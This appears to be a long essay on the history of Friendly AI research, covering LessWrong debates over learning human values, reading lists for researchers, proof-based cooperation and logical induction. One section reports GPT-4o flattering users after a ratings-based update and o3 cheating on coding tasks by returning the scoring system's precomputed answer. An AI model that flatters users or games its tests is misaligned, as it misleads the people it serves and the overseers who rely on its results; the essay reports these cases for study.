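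The critic argued that people working on Friendly AI will stop when they reach a mental state C, in which they are convinced they have the answer, with no oracle to tell them whether they are right. The critic's last suggestion was therefore to define C formally and build an AI that provably pursues only the creation of that state. This would give the field a measurable criterion of success.

The critic, who had first asked for less mathematics, ended up with a formally defined goal. That goal fails Nesov's earlier test, because the easiest way to convince people may be to persuade them of something false or to alter their brains. Nesov was right that measuring conviction doesn't settle what people should be convinced of, but he had no alternative definition.

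### Learning values by asking people

Another LessWrong thread returned to the subject in January 2011. A commenter suggested treating "consider the designer's ideals" like handwriting recognition, which engineers handle by training a program instead of writing out rules. Engineers could also train an AI to ask for clarification in ambiguous cases.

The idea's main opponent, who is unidentified in the thread, replied that anyone who needs to answer the AI's questions or give it instructions is doing something wrong. They linked to an essay in which Yudkowsky, who distrusted introspection, proposed starting from the human brain itself, perhaps by scanning it.

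A commenter who had worked in software testing asked how anyone could know that the scan had worked. If the AI reported that a man really wanted to kill his father and sleep with his mother, and he denied it, that could mean the AI knew him better than he knew himself, or that it had a bug. The tester thought that an AI that didn't need to ask questions would be the faulty one, at least for the first ten thousand scans. People might need decades of experience before they trusted a scan over introspection.

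The opponent argued that designers should make the AI correct "on strong theoretical grounds" and use tests only to check the theory's assumptions where possible. The AI would have to give predictably better answers even where people disagreed with it, and some of the questions it faced couldn't be put to a human.

The tester suggested that the opponent might have meant that designers could write an AI that was provably a good scientist, let it design the scanner and calibrate its own models of the brain, and then only spot-check the results. If so, the tester called it "a pretty good argument". The opponent said this was closer, but had no idea what kind of system could play that role. The opponent also called the plan of telling an AI what people think it should learn "fundamentally broken", and added that if nothing better was possible, "too bad for humanity".

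Each side had found a weakness in the other's plan. Testing can't cover questions that no person can judge. In a separate thread, a commenter similarly argued that a test might show that an AI definitely has the wrong values, but can't confirm that it has the right ones, because nobody knows what the right ones are. But the theory didn't exist yet, so it couldn't make anything correct, and the tester was asking what engineers should do in the meantime.

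In an undated comment elsewhere on the site, Nesov gave another reason to distrust direct questions. People asked how happy they are with their lives these days may in effect report their current mood. He thought that human behaviour doesn't closely follow any coherent goals, and that if people have such goals, they are too loosely connected to what people do and expect to be apparent. This counts against reading values directly from answers or behaviour, and is also a problem for anyone who hopes to derive a formal preference from people.

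In the January thread, a commenter whom others called Jacob was more optimistic. He thought ethics was so complex that only human language could express it succinctly, and that an AI could learn to model and value other people's preferences much as humans do. He also thought that if people built an AI somewhat better than themselves by their own moral standards, it could build a still better one, leading to what he called a "benevolence explosion". Others objected that an AI has no reason to build a successor with different goals from its own, so the first AI's mistakes would persist. The software tester preferred to express ethics in a formal language, so that its meaning wouldn't change when the AI rewrote its own code.

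### The fields Nesov called "mostly useless"

In September 2011 Nesov wrote that machine learning, general AI, philosophy, game theory, algorithmic complexity, cognitive science and neuroscience seemed to him "mostly useless (beyond the basics)" for working out what a Friendly AI should value, while pure mathematics seemed potentially useful. Nesov can be identified as the writer because, when someone asked which areas of mathematics stood out, another commenter replied with a link to "his" reading list.

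Several readers objected. One was surprised to see cognitive science, and perhaps game theory, on the list, unless Nesov meant only what those fields had found so far. Another had the opposite intuition about neuroscience. A third pointed out that if a Friendly AI is supposed to work out what people would want under better conditions, neuroscience should help establish what they want to begin with. One commenter who mostly agreed with Nesov wanted to add algorithmic information theory and theoretical computer science to the useful subjects.

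Nesov almost certainly wrote the reply on neuroscience, which repeated the argument about the uploads in a more modest form. Even complete knowledge of brains wouldn't help "right now", because nobody had the conceptual insight to use it. Neuroscientists were also mainly building general accounts of roughly how brains work rather than collecting that sort of data, and those accounts probably wouldn't be detailed enough to capture the complexity of human values.

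This claim is about the order of work, so neuroscience could still matter later. It holds only if the insight comes from somewhere other than the data, which the critic of 2010 had denied. The view didn't become settled policy among people working on Friendly AI, since a 2013 list of courses for researchers included both AI and cognitive science.

### How developers now give models their values

AI companies have since taken an approach much closer to the critic's. They train models on enormous amounts of human writing, which gives the models a detailed but imperfect picture of what people want, and then train them further to behave in ways the company approves of. None of this requires a formal definition of preference. Fortune (2024) reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, thought a system could follow human principles if people could articulate what those meant "in a bunch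 of different cases". Altman also described a thought experiment, close to the proposal of January 2011, in which an AI talks to everyone for a couple of hours about their values and then accepts that it can't make everybody happy all the time.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that it uses in training its Claude models. The document describes in ordinary English the character and conduct the company wants, usually with reasons. Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, and the constitution uses words such as "good" and "ethical" in their normal sense without defining them. Jacob had expected designers to express ethics in human language, while the software tester of 2011 would have wanted a more formal basis.

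The failures also provide some evidence for Nesov's side. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. This is a mild case of the problem with feel(x), since training on people's reactions made the model better at getting those reactions. The model had done well on the usual tests, although some expert testers thought it seemed slightly off.

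A second case shows that an AI can understand a goal without having it. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes cheated on programming tasks. When asked to write a fast program, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed and returned that instead. When METR asked o3 whether the user intended this, it answered no ten times out of ten. The critic had hoped that an AI with a good model of people could work out what they wanted, but o3 cheated even though it could tell that the user did not intend it.

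The critic could fairly answer that researchers learned about both failures by building and testing systems, and that ten pure mathematics textbooks wouldn't have revealed either. Learned values have also worked well enough for ordinary use, which Nesov's argument gave little reason to expect. But OpenAI could withdraw its update because people noticed the flattery, and METR could recognise cheating because it knew what the task was for. Neither episode tested Nesov's hardest cases, which were questions that no human can understand and goals that must survive a very long series of self-modifications.

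## Whether these were the right subjects to study

Nesov began to doubt his choice of books within a year. In September 2011, a reader questioned the inclusion of category theory and could only guess that it might help with representing knowledge. The reader also complained that the list caught people up on a year-old discussion and then added some general mathematics texts. Nesov agreed about the books but defended the posts, because decision theory had hardly changed since he chose them. He said he wasn't ready to write a new version.

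That November, Nesov added a note to *Recommended Reading for Friendly AI Research*, directly above the ten books, saying that he no longer endorsed their scope, the emphasis, some of the entries or the gaps between entries. He didn't name those entries or give his reasons. The note covers only the books. He left in place the introductions, the works on decision theory and his statement that mathematics seemed the most relevant tool for thinking about Friendly AI.

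By late November 2011 Nesov had also written general advice on learning pure mathematics, which he described as perhaps "notes to my past self". The advice makes the course longer without dropping any of its subjects. He told readers not to skip any undergraduate topic, and gave examples including geometry, number theory, complex analysis and differential equations, which none of the ten books is about. He recommended studying every topic several times, with one or two undergraduate books and one or two graduate ones. He still wanted people to learn topology and category theory, because he saw mathematics as a single discipline in which each basic topic helps with the others.

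In another comment he warned against books that need two or three readings, because they take more time, leave a less fluent understanding, and fade from memory sooner. He thought it more efficient to read the easiest book that contains something unfamiliar, and to repeat this until the hard book becomes easy. Someone studying alone would find that advice difficult to follow with this list, which goes from an informal set theory introduction to research-level independence proofs in three books.

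### The lists that followed

Louie Helm, who worked at MIRI, published a longer list in early 2013. *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers* covers 22 university subjects, with courses at four leading universities and textbooks for self-study. In 2014, Soares replaced it with *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, which gives a shorter set of basics followed by papers on particular problems. According to Soares, Helm had included whatever seemed useful or somewhat relevant, while the new guide kept only what a reader needed to understand MIRI's work at the time.

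| Subject | Nesov, 2010 | Helm, 2013 | MIRI's guide, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic and set theory | Five books | Five courses | Among the basics |
| Category theory | Two books, plus one on sets from its standpoint | One course | Not among the basics |
| Topology | Two books | None | Not among the basics |
| Abstract algebra | One book | None | Not among the basics |
| Computability | No separate book | One course | Among the basics |
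| Probability | None | Three courses | Among the basics |
| Machine learning and AI | None | One course each | Not among the basics at first; added later |
| Cognitive science | None | One course, plus one on biases | Not among the basics |
| Decision theory | Most of the posts, a book and a draft paper | A closing suggestion | A research topic with its own papers |
| Game theory | None | A closing suggestion | One textbook, under decision theory |

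Logic and set theory appear on all three lists. MIRI's copy of the 2014 guide even recommended one of the textbooks on Nesov's list, Enderton's introduction to logic, for research on self-modifying agents. A reader who asked whether a harder book was also necessary was told that Enderton alone was enough.

Only Nesov listed books devoted to topology and abstract algebra. Helm asked at the start whether aspiring researchers should study topology or ring theory, a branch of algebra, and then recommended neither. Helm kept category theory because it might let researchers apply tools from other parts of mathematics to problems of self-reference, truth and consistency. That possibility is the nearest thing to an answer to the reader of September 2011.

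The later lists added computability and probability. The omission of probability is the hardest gap in the 2010 list to justify, because an agent that lacks a proof needs some way to judge what is likely, and Nesov himself came to see the reliance on complete proofs as a serious limit. One defence is that the decision theory he was teaching didn't use probability. A commenter in a later LessWrong discussion made this point, but granted that working only with proofs simplifies the problem "to a ridiculous degree".

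The Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, arranged its *Annotated Bibliography of Recommended Materials* very differently. It has fourteen categories, including reward design, transparency, cognitive science and moral theory, and each entry has a priority from 1 to 5. In the theoretical background category, two sets of machine learning course materials have top priority, and an introductory logic text has a 2. One category covers theoretical work of the kind MIRI did. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, Nesov's choice for a short introduction, also has top priority in this bibliography.

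### The argument over Helm's list

Helm wrote that Friendly AI had at first looked like a programming problem but was mostly a mathematics problem. Luke Muehlhauser, a colleague at MIRI, explained in the comments that most of the open problems were still philosophical. They had to be turned into mathematical problems and then solved, so MIRI wanted to hire mathematicians before programmers. Muehlhauser cited two precedents: von Neumann and Morgenstern, who reduced rational choice to a few axioms, and Claude Shannon, who did something similar for information.

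Muehlhauser had also said this would probably require "new fundamental math". A commenter objected that existing mathematics seemed powerful enough to express most problems, and that nobody could tell what the work would require while the subject was so confused. The commenter still thought only a mathematical theory could give an accurate enough understanding, and suggested training in logic, type theory, formal languages, probability and computability. Muehlhauser accepted the objection and deleted the word "fundamental".

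Other commenters thought Helm had left out essential subjects. One wanted game theory, social choice and mechanism design (the study of how to design rules that lead self-interested participants to a good result), since a Friendly AI would have to deal with other agents and might have to combine many people's preferences. Another agreed and recommended a book with over a hundred pages on how the choice of voting system changes the outcome. Nesov's list has the same gap, which matters because an account of one agent's preference doesn't explain what to do when two people want incompatible things.

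Another commenter said researchers should study what human values are and how the brain implements them. The commenter thought people at MIRI expected to find a general theory of how to idealise someone's ethics and then feed data about the brain into it. The commenter called this "somewhat utopian" and thought that even a rough picture from psychologists would help in designing the theory. Helm replied that the list would have had many more philosophy and psychology courses if most of them weren't so badly wrong. This reply criticises how the subjects are taught but doesn't address the commenter's argument for studying human values.

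One commenter, who had studied computer science without taking most of the computing courses on Helm's list, doubted that anyone needed more than a passing knowledge of those subjects yet and suggested cryptography instead. Cryptographers have spent thousands of person-years trying to prove that systems are secure, so their record gives some idea of how far a proof of Friendliness could be trusted. Another commenter thought Helm's list was quite good if readers combined it with Nesov's, though Nesov had stopped endorsing his own list more than a year earlier.

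### Cooperation by proof

Two results on these problems show which parts of the mathematics researchers ended up using. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues published the earlier one in 2014, in a paper on robust cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They considered programs that can read each other's source code and play the game once. A simple approach is for a program to cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but then a trivial difference in the code prevents cooperation.

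Their alternative is a program, FairBot, that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other. Let A mean that the first cooperates, B that the second does, and □X that X is provable. The two programs then satisfy:

- A ↔ □B
- B ↔ □A

Suppose there is a proof of "A and B". Then there is a proof of A and a proof of B, so by the two lines above both programs cooperate. This reasoning also works inside the formal system, so the system proves "if 'A and B' is provable, then A and B". By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if X is provable, then X" can also prove X. So the system proves "A and B", each program finds the proof it was looking for, and both cooperate.

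The two FairBots can have different code, and a FairBot still defects against a program that always defects. But it also cooperates with programs that would cooperate whatever it did, so it misses the chance to exploit them. The paper describes another program, PrudentBot, that exploits those programs and still cooperates with FairBot. Soares notes that if two agents act only on what they can prove about each other, the time needed to work out what they will do grows only with the square of the size of the problem.

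To follow this argument, a reader needs logic at about Enderton's level and provability logic, the study of statements like the two above. Nesov's list had no book devoted to provability logic, while MIRI's guide recommended at least five chapters of one. The argument uses no topology or category theory. It assumes programs that can search through proofs without limit, but in 2016 Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with bounded resources and applied it to the same game.

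### Probabilities for mathematical statements

The other result deals with uncertainty about mathematics. Soares illustrates the problem with a box that contains an elaborate machine. A ball dropped in at the top comes out of one of two chutes. A person who doesn't know which machine is in the box is uncertain in the ordinary way. Another person might know exactly how the machine works but not have time to work out where the ball will go. Standard probability theory can't represent the second person's uncertainty, because it assumes that reasoners know everything that follows from what they know.

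Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues proposed an answer in *Logical Induction* (2016). They treated degrees of belief as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 30 cents represents a belief of 30 percent. Over time, a slow but reliable process proves more statements. The prices meet the paper's criterion if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

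This criterion rules out many kinds of bad reasoning. If the prices repeatedly did not reflect a pattern that a fast program could detect, a trader could use that program to get rich. So the prices have to reflect the pattern, even where nobody has proved it yet. For example, if no efficient method can predict some very remote digits of π, the price of "this digit is 7" should settle at around 10 cents. The paper also gives an algorithm that meets the criterion, but it is far too slow to use.

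The algorithm has to set prices that leave the traders no profitable bet, but the traders' bets depend on the prices. It resolves this circularity with Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which any continuous map from a solid ball to itself leaves at least one point in place. The theorem belongs to topology, the subject the later lists left out. Löb's theorem also depends on a fixed point, a sentence that refers to its own provability.

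Scott Garrabrant later drew a practical lesson from this, which Soares's guide quotes. When people asked what mathematics to study for this research, he gave two answers. One was to learn enough to understand all the fixed-point theorems. The other was that the introductory class in every subfield had helped, and later classes much less. Both answers support the breadth of Nesov's list, and its inclusion of topology in particular, although it is possible to learn one theorem without reading two topology textbooks. They count against the last three books, which are the most advanced, and against his aim of reaching graduate level before anything else.

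*Logical Induction* gives an agent a sensible way to hold beliefs when it has no proof, which the theory on Nesov's list couldn't do. It doesn't define what people value or settle how an agent should reason about an action it isn't going to take, where accurate beliefs can still lead to a bad choice.

### Whether the theory applies to real systems

In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI’s plan* (2013), Fox and Sotala questioned the strategy of perfecting a theory and then implementing it. They argued that any working AI would have to take shortcuts that left it far from the design the proofs covered, and that the proofs might contain mistakes. Teams that didn't wait for a theory would also probably finish first. Fox and Sotala therefore wanted someone to work on imperfect safety measures for imperfect systems. They preferred a 40 percent chance of a method that was 40 percent safe, which multiplies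 out to 16 percent, to a 10 percent chance of complete safety.

Yudkowsky replied that a plan that looks 40 percent safe may in fact have almost no chance of being safe. If an AI rewrites itself a billion times, and each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals, the probability that the goals survive every rewrite is about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. He thought only people who held themselves to a higher standard would examine a design closely enough to notice this. He advised isolating a subproblem and solving it beyond doubt.

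This is a good reason to distrust rough estimates of safety, but it doesn't show that results about ideal agents will apply to the AI that someone eventually builds. A cryptography researcher who mostly sided with Yudkowsky gave the awkward example of a false theorem published in a respected journal. The counterexample came to light after a student tried to implement the theorem.

The same argument arose on LessWrong over the 2014 guide. A programmer trying to build a general AI at home called MIRI's work irrelevant, arguing that every real system simplifies the theory and may lose whatever made it safe. Soares replied by comparing the work to computer chess. In 1950 Shannon described a method that would play perfect chess on an impossibly fast computer. Building a machine that could beat Kasparov took nearly another half century, but Shannon had made the problem clear without knowing the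 programming tricks of the day. Soares thought Friendly AI researchers were still looking for their equivalent of that method.

Sotala had some sympathy with Soares but pointed out that Shannon at least knew the rules of chess. Someone looking for a method to win every possible game, he argued, would probably have produced nothing useful. Similarly, practical AI research might show that the standard account of rational choice is the wrong framework, and theorists who weren't following that research would go on working within it. Soares agreed that theorists need to understand computation, but compared the AI textbooks of the time to assembly language manuals, which Shannon could have done without.

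The comparison with chess is weakest at the point Sotala chose, because everyone agrees on what counts as checkmate, while Friendly AI research lacked a definition of success. The AI that companies went on to build has also widened the gap between theory and practice. In the 2013 conversation about MIRI's strategy that Open Philanthropy published, a participant expected the fastest route to general AI to be a "massive kluge" of machine learning and other techniques, with a very different structure from anything designed for safety. The leading systems of 2026 are large trained networks, and nobody derived them from a theory of ideal agents. A developer cannot use either of the two theorems to find out what such a network values.

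### What became of this research

MIRI had started to widen its advice by 2016, when it added a research agenda focused on machine learning. Its guide now includes statistics, machine learning and AI among the basics. In a note of March 2019, MIRI told computer scientists and software engineers that they could apply to work there without knowing any of its research. For the older line of work, by then called agent foundations, it recommended an introduction called "Embedded Agency" and a set of exercises on fixed points. In June 2022 MIRI added that it was hiring less, and sent newcomers to other guides first.

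A MIRI researcher who joined in 2015 later summed up the thinking behind the reading list. The researcher said that people who want to understand anything well should start with mathematics, and that people entering a field without an established method should concentrate on breadth and foundations. The researcher gave logic, probability, information theory and topology as examples of mathematics that bears on how minds form beliefs. Apart from the two subjects Nesov left out, these examples are closer to his selection than either Helm's list or the 2014 guide.

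BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has since removed agent foundations from its introductory course, according to a reader's comment under *How educational courses help build fields*. The reader was tempted to start a separate course for people who already knew the basics, reasoning that progress in agent foundations depends less on large numbers of people.

Researchers also disagree about what the theory is for. In a LessWrong exchange, one said the aim was to find out "what the heck is up with agency at all" and to make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. A critic asked to see the predictions, and compared the work to string theory, which tries to explain ordinary particles by reasoning about extreme energies. The critic had come to doubt the idealised models because nobody had managed to connect them to real systems. Logical induction and cooperation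 by proof don't provide such predictions, but they show that the field could make vague questions precise and answer some of them.

Nesov kept returning to the old puzzles. In a comment from 2021 or earlier, he argued that an agent can lose control over some of its copies by thinking too much, the weak predictor problem he had discussed in 2012. By April 2024 he was also writing about the economics of large AI models. He thought training runs costing more than $10–50 billion would depend on whether cheaper models kept becoming more useful, for example by fixing software that failed to build.
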